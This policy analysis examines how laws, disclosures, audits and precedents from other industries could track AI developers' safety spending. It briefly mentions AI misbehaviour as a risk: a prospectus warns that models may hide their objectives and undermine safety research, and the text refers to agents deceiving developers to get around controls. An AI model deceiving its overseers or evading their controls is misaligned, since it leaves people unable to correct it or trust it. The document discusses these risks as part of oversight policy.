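California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will follow in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
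| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Same | All general-purpose models, with extra duties from about 10²⁵ calculations |
| Developers with the most duties | Annual revenue above $500m | Same | Any size, if the model is above the threshold |
| What the public sees | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Same | A summary of the training data |
| What officials see | Summaries of risks from internal use, and serious incidents within 15 days | The same summaries, incidents within 72 hours, and a list of large owners | Technical documentation on request, and serious incidents |
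| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Safety spending figure required | No | No | No |

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff follow it. A safety budget would fit well in that description, but the law doesn't require one.

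SB 53 also makes a large developer follow its own framework. If the law had existed in 2023 and OpenAI had put the Superalignment pledge in its framework, California's attorney general could have sued over the missing compute, although the pledge's loose wording would have helped OpenAI's defence. Developers therefore have a good reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks. They can also change them at any time, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A pledge in a framework would bind a company only until it was willing to explain publicly why it was dropping the pledge, but even this modest protection is more than the Superalignment team had.

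A developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. This probably covers a false claim, even in a blog post, about how much compute goes to controlling dangerous models, but not one about spending on children's safety.

Employees who work on serious safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate. So if a developer promised a team compute in its framework and never provided it, the team's researchers could tell the state instead of having to speak anonymously to reporters, as the Superalignment sources did.

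The public sees much less than the state does. Risk summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and companies can black out trade secrets in the documents they publish. The disclosure law also defines incidents narrowly. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face wouldn't clearly count if nobody was hurt, unless the AI agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls. California's attorney general is investigating that break-in anyway, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

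A single fine under SB 53 would hardly affect Anthropic, which earns $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The bad publicity might hurt it more. California may add to these rules, since it is also working on mandatory safety standards and oversight. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps on November 18.

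New York copied much of California's law when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026. The amendment lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York requires developers to disclose more about their ownership than California does. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer only has to name owners of 50% or more.

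OpenAI will therefore probably have to name its Foundation, Microsoft and any other investor with a 5% stake. This could help officials spot circular investments, though a supplier with a smaller stake, or one that had only guaranteed OpenAI's rent, would not appear. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a developer that doesn't file. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but it is unclear from the law whether the public will see who owns them.

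The companies will file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and is used to reading accounts. The office can add reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency, so it could try to ask for safety spending. But the law's examples cover incidents and safety plans, and a developer might argue that asking for a budget goes beyond what lawmakers intended.

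Both state laws could be short-lived, because the Trump administration is trying to replace state AI rules with a single federal law. The law firm Wiley noted the tension between this effort and New York's law in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's law gives officials access to more numbers. A developer's technical documentation must include the computing power used to train each model, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see it. Training is part of the total computing power an official would need to know to calculate the share going to safety, but the developer doesn't have to report how much it uses for safety.

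The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring developers to disclose what they spend on safety. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of staff, money and computing power to the people responsible for managing severe risks. The resources have to be appropriate to the risk, but the code sets no minimum, and companies don't have to publish the amounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

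The Commission can demand any information it needs to check compliance, so it could probably ask a company that signed the code for its safety budget. It could then fine the company for giving a misleading answer. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue. The Commission does not appear to have said whether it has asked any developer for its safety budget. In November 2025 it proposed changes to the AI Act, but these mainly concerned high-risk uses, such as hiring software, and would not require model developers to disclose their spending.

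### What companies have to tell investors

American securities law protects people who buy shares, so it covers safety only where safety affects an investment. An S-1 has to describe the main risks to the company. If it misstates a material fact or leaves out one that it needed to include, people who bought the shares can sue, generally without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

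*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page filing on risks. The company warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also said that its own models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine this work. It added that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" as they get better at hiding their objectives.

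The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. This is useful financial information because a developer that can't insure against a disaster probably couldn't pay for all the harm itself. The threat of lawsuits would then give it too little reason to spend on prevention, as with the plant that saved money by cutting maintenance.

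But a company can warn that its safety research may fail and still not disclose how many people do that research. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break the main federal rule against securities fraud. A company breaks the rule if it tells a half-truth, which is a statement made misleading by what it omits. An S-1 has stricter requirements, but none of them specifically mentions a safety budget.

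Investors' chances of winning a lawsuit therefore depend heavily on what the company said. The statements in this table are invented, and for all of them we assume that safety spending matters to investors.

| Statement | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "We care deeply about safety." | Too vague for investors to rely on |
| "We believe our safety teams have the resources they need." | An opinion, but misleading if managers knew of a serious shortage |
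| "Our safety teams could run short of compute." | Misleading if they already had |
| "We will give safety 10% of our compute next year." | Misleading if the company had no intention of doing so |
| "We gave safety 10% of our compute last year." | A factual claim that investors can challenge if it is false |

Courts call statements like the first one puffery. In 2019, a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna because the company's statements about compliance were too generic. But the mining company Massey Energy had cited specific injury rates when it promoted its safety record. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, investors sued over its safety claims. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

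The Massey settlement shows that a false safety claim can cost a company far more than a state fine. But the settlement compensated shareholders, and it came only after the miners had died. The threat of such a lawsuit also encourages developers to be vague, because a developer that publishes an exact figure for safety spending takes on a legal risk that its rivals avoid by making only general claims about their caution.

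OpenAI is also subject to the rule against securities fraud, because the rule covers private share sales. Its investors could sue if it deliberately lied to them about safety spending. But OpenAI can show investors its figures in confidence, in which case the public gains very little.

Chakravorti criticized the whole approach in Fortune in October 2026. He accepted that Anthropic had described many dangers, but argued that its prospectus presents them only as possible harm to Anthropic. The company warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". With Oxfam, Chakravorti has built a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a doctor in Poland whose skills declined from relying on AI. He found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance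 on AI once and never mentions this loss of skills.

Chakravorti is right about the gap, but Anthropic was responding to what securities law requires. The more useful part of his article is his proposal for a second prospectus. A company would have to say who checks its AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it, which it could hardly do properly without discussing its staff.

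### Advertised claims and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against any AI developer that misleads its customers, whether or not the company is listed. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands, each more than 50 pages long, for records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. On October 26, the day Anthropic's prospectus became public, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

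The reported list of documents does not include safety budgets. The demands are long and concern safeguards in general, so they may well cover spending records too. Even if they do, the answers would normally stay confidential unless the FTC used them in a lawsuit or described them in a settlement.

The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A developer that advertised that a tenth of its compute went to safety would need records supporting that figure beforehand. The FTC could win a case by showing that the developer had no such evidence, without working out the true percentage. Investors suing over the same claim would usually have to show that it was false or misleading.

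This comes closer than any of the AI laws to making a developer count its safety spending, but it applies only to developers that choose to advertise a figure. The FTC would also have to show that the claim was likely to influence customers. That might be easy if the developer had used the claim to win over cautious businesses, but harder if the claim appeared only in a research paper. A developer's vague praise of its own safety work carries as little legal risk in advertising as in a prospectus.

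The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first misleading claim. It can get an order against the company and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. States also have their own consumer protection laws. Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day as the FTC's demands, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Because these allegations are about the product's safety, the states wouldn't need to know what OpenAI spent to prove them.

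### Charities and public benefit corporations

OpenAI is subject to an extra rule because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general, who in return did not oppose the plan. The agreement requires the Foundation to properly staff and resource its Safety and Security Committee. This is the only one of these rules that makes the owner of a named American developer pay for a safety body, but it doesn't appear to specify an amount or require the Foundation to publish one.

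Another part of the agreement was much easier to check. The Foundation had a year to appoint one more director who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, which made two such directors out of 11. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes this as the bare minimum but agrees that OpenAI met the requirement. Outsiders cannot confirm that the requirement on the committee's resources was met. The attorney general could presumably ask to see those resources, and go to court if the Foundation had broken the agreement.

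The Foundation also has to file an annual tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. Charities must describe their three largest programs on the form and state how much each one cost, and company accounts have no equivalent breakdown. Spending on AI safety would therefore have its own published figure if it were one of the Foundation's three largest programs and the Foundation reported it separately.

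Form 990 covers only the Foundation, so it can't show what OpenAI's researchers receive. It can also come late, because extensions let a charity file its 2026 return as late as November 2027. A large charity that files late or leaves out required information faces a fine of roughly $120 a day, up to about $60,000, but one that fails to file for three years in a row loses its tax exemption.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Each must send its shareholders a statement, at least once every two years, about how it has served its public purpose and the people its conduct affects. The board chooses the goals and the standards for measuring progress, and the statement must include facts based on those standards. If Anthropic's board chose the share of compute used for safety as a standard, the company would have to report that share to its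 shareholders. But the board can choose other standards, and Delaware doesn't require the company to publish the statement.

Chakravorti complained that Anthropic's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort instead of results. A safety budget would also measure effort, so it wouldn't fully satisfy him, but outsiders could check it more easily than a description of good intentions.

Delaware sets no fine for a weak statement. Shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least $2 million of shares or 2% of the company, whichever is less. Many investment funds own that much of Anthropic. But members of the public can't bring such a case, and a fund that bought shares to make money has little reason to demand a larger safety budget.

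### The White House Accord and outside auditors

The newest safety promises are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would then check this independently and report to a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the two-page accord creates no new legal requirements.

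The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

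The auditors will assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quoted the accord at length. They will check that models don't break into other computer systems, but they won't check a budget. Each company also promised to form an internal team, which it could do by appointing two people.

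A good auditor might still learn a lot about a company's resources. If monitoring missed a dangerous agent because three people were reviewing thousands of alerts a day, the auditor should tell the board committee. But the accord doesn't appear to require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, and each company hires its own auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for breaking it. A company that falsely told customers it had complied could still face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines.

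California is setting up a more formal system through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. The laws set criteria for organizations that verify AI systems and create a state registry of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the laws cover. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared that California's standards would conflict with national and international ones still in development.

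These audits will examine the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Since California doesn't require a safety budget, an auditor would have little reason to check one, unless the developer had written a spending pledge into its own framework.

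## How have other industries made safety money visible and hard to divert?

Governments have tried to track safety spending in other industries for decades. In increasing order of strictness, they have made companies publish a figure for their safety spending, compare what they spent with an agreed plan, or hold the money where they can't use it for anything else. Each arrangement needs different things from the government that sets it up.

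### Counting what factories spend on pollution control

In 1973 the US Census Bureau began asking manufacturers what they spent on reducing pollution. Its Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures survey had the same problem as a safety budget, which is that spending with two purposes is hard to classify. A lot of equipment that reduces pollution also helps to make the product.

The U.S. Census Bureau (2006) told factories to include only spending "whose primary purpose is environmental protection" in the 2005 survey. A chimney filter clearly qualifies, but a furnace bought to save fuel doesn't, even if it also halves emissions. When pollution control was one part of a bigger project, the Bureau told factories to report the extra cost of that part. If a paper mill buys a clean boiler for $10 million when a dirtier one would have cost $8.5 million, it should report $1.5 million. The mill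 therefore has to know the price of a boiler it didn't buy, which gets difficult once regulators have banned the dirtier kind and nobody sells it.

The survey still produced usable numbers. Manufacturers spent $5.9 billion on pollution control equipment in 2005 and $20.7 billion on operating costs, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Manufacturers Spending Billions on Pollution Prevention* (2008). Those sums were less than 5% of the sector's new capital spending and less than 1% of its revenue, respectively. This is fairly good evidence that a government office can define a mixed cost well enough to measure it. But the Census Bureau keeps each factory's answers confidential and publishes only totals, so outsiders could never use the survey to check whether a particular company had kept a promise.

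The survey's biggest weakness was its funding. The government dropped it after 1994 to save money and brought back a substantially different version for 1999, whose data were of limited use, according to *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing* (2014). The Environmental Protection Agency then paid for a redesign. The U.S. Census Bureau lists 2005 as the last year the survey covered, so its latest results are more than 20 years old.

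### Putting mine safety records in financial reports

Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, covers safety results rather than spending. It requires mining companies that report to the SEC to list safety violations, proposed fines and deaths at their American mines in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also tell investors within four business days if an inspector issues an imminent danger order, which requires people to leave a dangerous part of a mine. Congress passed the law a few months after the Massey Energy mine explosion.

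These records were already public on the mine safety regulator's website, so researchers could test whether it matters where a company publishes information. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners don't, before and after the rule. A change that affected all mines equally, such as a fall in the price of coal, should have shown up in both groups, so the difference between them is an estimate of the rule's effect.

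The study covered 151 mine owners that report to the SEC. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that inspectors issued about 11% fewer citations per inspection hour at these owners' mines, relative to other mines, and that injuries fell by 13%. Those figures come from a working paper, and a conference version by Christensen and colleagues put both declines at about 11%. The miners also produced less per hour, which suggests that the companies slowed down for safety rather than just improving their paperwork.

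Investors reacted to facts that were already public, and the researchers think this is because the financial reports made more of them aware of safety problems. In an early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, they found that a company lost an average of 0.39% of its value when it disclosed an imminent danger order, or almost $20 million for a company worth $5 billion.

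The comparison isn't a true experiment, though. Companies that report to the SEC tend to be larger, and inspectors and journalists may have watched large mining companies more closely after the Massey explosion. That could explain part of the improvement.

The rule depends on government inspectors, who must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and record violations under common standards, so a mining company can't improve its record by choosing a narrower definition of a violation. If AI developers had to add a safety page to their financial reports now, they would have no comparable record to include.

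### How Pacific Gas and Electric spent its gas money

On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying dozens of homes. California sets PG&E's prices, so investigators could compare what the company had spent on its pipelines with what the state had allowed it to charge customers for them.

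Every few years, a Californian utility forecasts its costs. The California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, approves an amount and sets prices that cover it, plus a permitted profit for shareholders. If the utility then spends less than the approved amount, it generally keeps the difference until the next review. This rewards the utility for skipping maintenance as well as for becoming more efficient.

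After the explosion, the regulator's safety staff hired Overland Consulting to audit PG&E's gas transmission business, which runs the large pipelines that carry gas across the state. The audit's project manager, Harpster (2012), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster*, gave these revised results:

| | Approved | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, 1997–2010 | $1,021m | $981m | −$40m (−3.9%) |
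| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | $1,733m | $1,616m | −$117m (−6.7%) |
| Revenue, 1999–2010 | $5,286m | $5,530m | +$244m (+4.6%) |
| Average return on shareholders' investment, 1999–2010 | About 11.2% | 14.3% | About +3 points |

By Harpster's calculation, customers paid $435 million more than PG&E needed to earn its permitted profit.

PG&E's expert, Matthew O'Loughlin, found that the company had spent $19 million more than approved on operations and maintenance, and $262 million more than approved on capital projects. The two experts' figures for capital spending alone differed by $379 million. Brattle, the consulting firm that prepared PG&E's analysis, still says in its *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* that spending equaled or exceeded the approved amounts.

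Much of the dispute was about what the regulator had approved. Some of the prices came from settlements that didn't specify a budget for every year, so the experts had to reconstruct one. They also disagreed about whether to include $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the explosion. O'Loughlin included it, so the company's own accident made its spending appear more generous. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge has a similar problem, since even complete compute records wouldn't show how much OpenAI had promised for each year.

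The experts did agree that the business was very profitable. PG&E's own expert, O'Loughlin, estimated the surplus at $479.5 million, more than Harpster did, so the company could have afforded to spend more on safety. But underspending didn't necessarily cause the explosion. The pipe had been defective since workers installed it in 1956, so a bigger budget would have helped only if PG&E had used it to find such defects.

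The results of an audit also depend on the period it covers. PG&E spent only $32 million of an approved $75 million on capital projects in 1999, but it spent $133 million in 2002 and had made up most of its earlier shortfall by the end of that year. The six-year total therefore hides several years of delayed work, and the 1999 figures alone make the overall underspending look worse than it was.

Overland's second audit covered the smaller pipes that carry gas to homes. Overland found that PG&E hadn't spent $50 million it had collected for them and blamed ineffective management, but couldn't say exactly where the money had gone, according to Claims Journal (2013). PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently been spending more than it received from customers.

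The regulator eventually imposed a $1.6 billion penalty for San Bruno. PG&E's shareholders had to pay for $850 million of pipeline safety work, and the company couldn't earn a profit on most of it, according to Electricity Forum's *CPUC penalizes PG&E $1.6 billion for pipeline violations*. The $850 million is more than five times the $157 million that Harpster found PG&E had underspent.

### California's yearly spending reports

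According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Risk Spending Accountability Reports*, PG&E began filing regular spending reports in 2011, and the state's other large utilities followed. The reports now compare approved and actual spending for each safety, reliability or maintenance program and, where possible, count the work done, such as the number of repairs. A utility has to explain any operating cost that differs from the approved amount by more than $10 million, or by more than $5 million if the difference is also over 20% of that amount. The limits are twice as high for capital projects.

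In the *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025), staff at the California Public Utilities Commission reviewed PG&E's latest report. PG&E had spent $15.8 billion overall, 15.4% more than approved, but it had underspent heavily on some programs. It spent 27.3% less than approved on operations and maintenance for gas transmission and storage, which includes the kind of pipeline that exploded in San Bruno.

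A PG&E program to replace worn power lines outside the areas of highest fire risk had spent only $4.9 million of its $46.9 million. PG&E said it had moved the money to more urgent work, including emergency replacements, but it wouldn't say how much had gone to each program or when it expected to finish replacing the lines. The staff wrote that without those amounts it was "impossible to verify" whether the underspending was prudent.

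Cal Advocates, the office that represents customers before the regulator, said PG&E underspent on this program for five straight years, by a total of $101 million. It also said PG&E overspent by about $220 million on emergency replacements in 2024, and argued that neglecting the old lines had caused some of those emergencies. It had also complained about unaccounted-for money and inadequate answers in PG&E's previous report.

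A large difference between the approved and actual amounts can also have an innocent explanation. PG&E's emergency preparedness program appeared to be 79% under budget in 2024, but PG&E had recorded many of its costs under accounting codes that didn't exist when it filed its budget request. PG&E also spent $22 million on protecting gas pipes from excess pressure after the regulator had refused to fund that work. A strict rule against moving money would have prevented this spending, even though PG&E considered the problem one of its highest safety risks.

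Counting completed work helps, but a company can change how it counts. PG&E had approval for five jobs to treat corroded pipes and completed 23. Twelve of the 23 counted only because PG&E had lowered the minimum length of a qualifying job from 100 feet to 40. An AI developer could similarly double the number of safety tests it reports by splitting each test in two.

The system is much better at finding problems than at fixing them. The staff's review mostly recommends what PG&E should put in its next report. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) says the regulator doesn't regularly audit whether utilities spend money as authorized, although the law requires it to. Ava isn't a neutral source, because it buys electricity for customers in PG&E's area and wants PG&E's charges to be lower. The regulator has commissioned occasional audits, such as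 Crowe's (2021) of PG&E's wildfire spending, but these are a weak substitute for regular ones.

For some costs, California uses a stronger tool called a one-way balancing account. The regulator tracks the cost separately, and the utility has to return any unspent money to its customers, so it can't profit by skipping the work. PG&E recorded $1.3 billion of tree trimming and similar work in such an account in 2024. This is a mild form of ring-fencing, which means setting money aside by law or contract for one purpose only. PG&E can still move money between tree programs within the account, and it did. The protection also depends on accurate accounts, and an audit by the California Public Utilities Commission (2024) found that PG&E had misreported some of its balancing accounts.

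### Boeing's $455 million

Boeing's promise to the US Justice Department is probably the closest precedent for an AI developer's spending pledge, because it commits a fixed sum to a loosely defined purpose. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about a flight-control system. In 2021 it avoided a trial by promising to improve its fraud prevention, but in May 2024 prosecutors decided it had broken that agreement.

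Two months later, Boeing agreed to plead guilty and to invest at least $455 million in its compliance, quality and safety programs over three years of probation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) described this as about 75% more per year than Boeing had planned to spend on its compliance program in 2024.

That comparison gives an estimate of how much of the money was new. Spread over three years, $455 million is about $152 million a year. If that is 75% above the old budget, the old budget was about $87 million a year, and the increase is about $65 million a year. Over three years, the extra spending would be about $195 million, less than half of the headline sum.

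Even that much isn't guaranteed, because the old budget covered only compliance, while Boeing could count spending on quality and safety towards the new total. An aircraft maker has to pay for a lot of quality inspection anyway. If Boeing were already spending just $65 million a year on qualifying quality work, it could meet the target without any new spending. The spending clause lets Boeing count the cost of supporting the outside monitor and carrying out the monitor's recommendations, but not the monitor's fees. It doesn't specify what else qualifies.

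A federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal in December 2024. His concern was that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor, according to OPB (2025). Boeing and the prosecutors then negotiated the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), which kept the $455 million but weakened most of the outside checks:

| | Plea deal, July 2024 | Agreement, May 2025 |
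|---|---|---|
| Period for the $455 million | Three years of probation | July 2024 until the two-year agreement ends |
| Comparison with earlier spending | About 75% higher | None in the spending clause |
| Who receives proof of spending | Prosecutors and the court's probation office, at least once a year | Prosecutors, at least twice a year |
| Outside expert | Monitor chosen by the government | Consultant proposed by Boeing and approved by prosecutors |
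| What the public sees | Summary of the monitor's annual report | Nothing, unless prosecutors or the law require it |

More frequent proof is an improvement, but no one independent of Boeing and the prosecutors appears to be responsible for checking the $455 million. The consultant's job is to assess how well Boeing prevents fraud, and it doesn't clearly include that check.

O'Connor dismissed the criminal charge on November 6, 2025, but wrote that the new deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Fortune (2025) reported. He objected that Boeing would fix a dangerous culture with "a consultant of its own choosing", according to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case*. The government replied that Boeing had improved and that the aviation regulator was watching it more closely. Some of the victims' families appealed. They lost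 in March 2026, and the court refused to reconsider in May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

The agreement binds Boeing until at least May 2027, and prosecutors can charge the company if they decide it hasn't kept its promises. No AI developer faces such a severe penalty for breaking a spending pledge. But the decision is entirely up to the prosecutors, and Boeing does not appear to have published how much of the $455 million it has spent.

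### Trust funds for closing nuclear plants

Nuclear power companies have to set aside money that they can't spend on other things. Taking apart a reactor and cleaning up the site costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which the owners must pay after the plant has stopped earning money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, therefore makes them show during the plant's life that they will be able to pay.

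The NRC sets a minimum with a formula. For the most common type of reactor, the pressurized water reactor, it is:

minimum = ($75 million + $8,800 × heat output in megawatts) × (0.65 × labor + 0.13 × energy + 0.22 × waste burial)

The first part is the cost in 1986, capped at $105 million for the largest reactors. The terms in the second part are current costs as multiples of their 1986 levels. Suppose a reactor has a heat output of 3,000 megawatts, labor and energy costs have tripled, and burying the waste costs six times as much. The minimum is then $101.4 million × 3.66, or about $371 million. These increases are invented, but the result is within the $300 million to $400 million range the NRC gave in 2022 for the general cost of closing a reactor.

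Nuclear plant owners usually pay for decommissioning through a trust fund that is separate from their other assets and outside their control. They can spend 3% of the minimum amount required by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on planning, and another 20% after the plant has closed and they have sent the NRC a plan. To spend more, they must submit a detailed cost estimate for the site. This separation matters in a bankruptcy. When PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because of wildfire claims, the trusts for its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant remained set aside for closing it.

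Every two years, owners report on their funds to the NRC, which checks whether the funds are adequate. After the stock market crash of 2008, the funds for about two dozen reactors fell short. In the 2015 review, three Illinois reactors owned by the power company Exelon were short, but they had met the requirement by 2017, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018). That year all 100 operating reactors passed. They all passed again in 2021, according to Mondaq's *NRC Staff Issues Findings From 2021 Decommissioning Status Reports*.

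Passing is a little easier than it sounds, because the NRC lets owners assume their funds will grow. At growth of 2% a year above inflation, an owner that needs $400 million in 20 years can pass with $269 million today. The balances in the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* may also include guarantees from outside the trust. An owner can use a parent company's guarantee, for example, but that guarantee is much less useful if the parent fails too.

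The formula may also set the minimum too low. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, compared the formula's results with detailed cost estimates for 12 reactors. For five of them, the formula's result was only 57% to 76% of the estimated cost.

Nuclear plant owners have rarely been caught diverting money from their decommissioning trust funds. The NRC found four violations in 2023 and 2024, in which owners had spent a total of $266,000 on unrelated activities, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025). That is less than 0.1% of the cost of closing one typical reactor.

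However, the NRC may have missed other cases. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight*, a review for the agency's inspector general, recommended closer monitoring of how owners use the funds, more financial expertise, and written procedures. Such oversight is becoming more important as plants close and owners spend their savings. By September 2023, 23 sites had closed permanently or were being taken apart (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2024).

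### What these systems needed, and whether AI has it

| Example | Arrangement | Best evidence that it works | Main weakness | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution survey | Publishes a figure | Usable totals for a mixed cost | No company figures, and none after 2005 | A fixed definition and steady funding |
| Mine safety records | Publishes a figure | 11% fewer citations and 13% fewer injuries | Covers results, not spending | Government inspectors |
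| California's utility reports | Compares plan with outcome | Reveals large underspending on single programs | Few consequences | A regulator that approves budgets and sets prices |
| Boeing's agreement | Compares plan with outcome, in private | None published | Unclear how much money is new | A threat of prosecution |
| Nuclear trust funds | Holds money apart | Owners fixed shortfalls, and known misuse is tiny | The minimum may be too low | A regulator and a roughly known cost |

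The mining rule is the only one of these with a measured effect on safety, although it is one of the least strict. Researchers could measure its effect partly because it applied to only some mines, which gave them a comparison group. Nobody has a similar comparison for the nuclear trusts, which may well do more good than the mining rule.

AI developers' regulators lack the powers these systems relied on. None of them approves safety budgets in advance or sends inspectors to count violations the way the mine regulator does.

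No government sets the price of AI models, so there is no approved amount to compare with a developer's spending. A negotiated sum can serve the same purpose, as it did in Boeing's agreement, but Boeing accepted that sum under threat of prosecution, and someone had the power to demand proof. AI developers write their own pledges and usually don't have to prove that they kept them.

A known cost is the hardest of these conditions for AI to meet. Engineers have decommissioned nuclear plants before, so the NRC can estimate the cost of decommissioning another, even if its formula sometimes gives too low a figure. Nobody knows what it would cost to make advanced AI safe, or whether money alone could do it. Ring-fencing could keep a safety budget from being cut in a bad year, but it couldn't show that the budget was large enough.

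AI safety research also differs from nuclear decommissioning in its timing. A nuclear owner saves for work that mostly happens after a plant closes, so its trust can sit untouched for decades. Safety research has to happen while a developer is building its models. Researchers' needs change quickly, so a fund with narrow rules could leave them with money for last year's tests when they need to run different ones.

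## How could an AI developer's safety budget be tracked and checked?

Outsiders can already roughly estimate how much effort developers put into safety by counting their safety papers and safety staff. These counts don't measure budgets, but they take little work and don't require a company's permission.

### Counting papers and people

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examined 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Its author used a Google model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety, then estimated how the share changed over time. OpenAI's safety share seemed to be rising, and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. Anthropic's had clearly fallen, which surprised the author because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

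Anthropic may not be doing less safety research, though. It publishes many of its safety results only on a separate website that the count left out, and its product teams may have started writing more. OpenAI's 59 posts also come to only about six a year, so reclassifying one could shift a typical year's safety share by about 17 percentage points. The biggest problem is that companies keep secret most of the work that improves their best models. The count therefore compares safety research with whatever else a company is willing to publish, which for Google DeepMind includes a lot of natural science.

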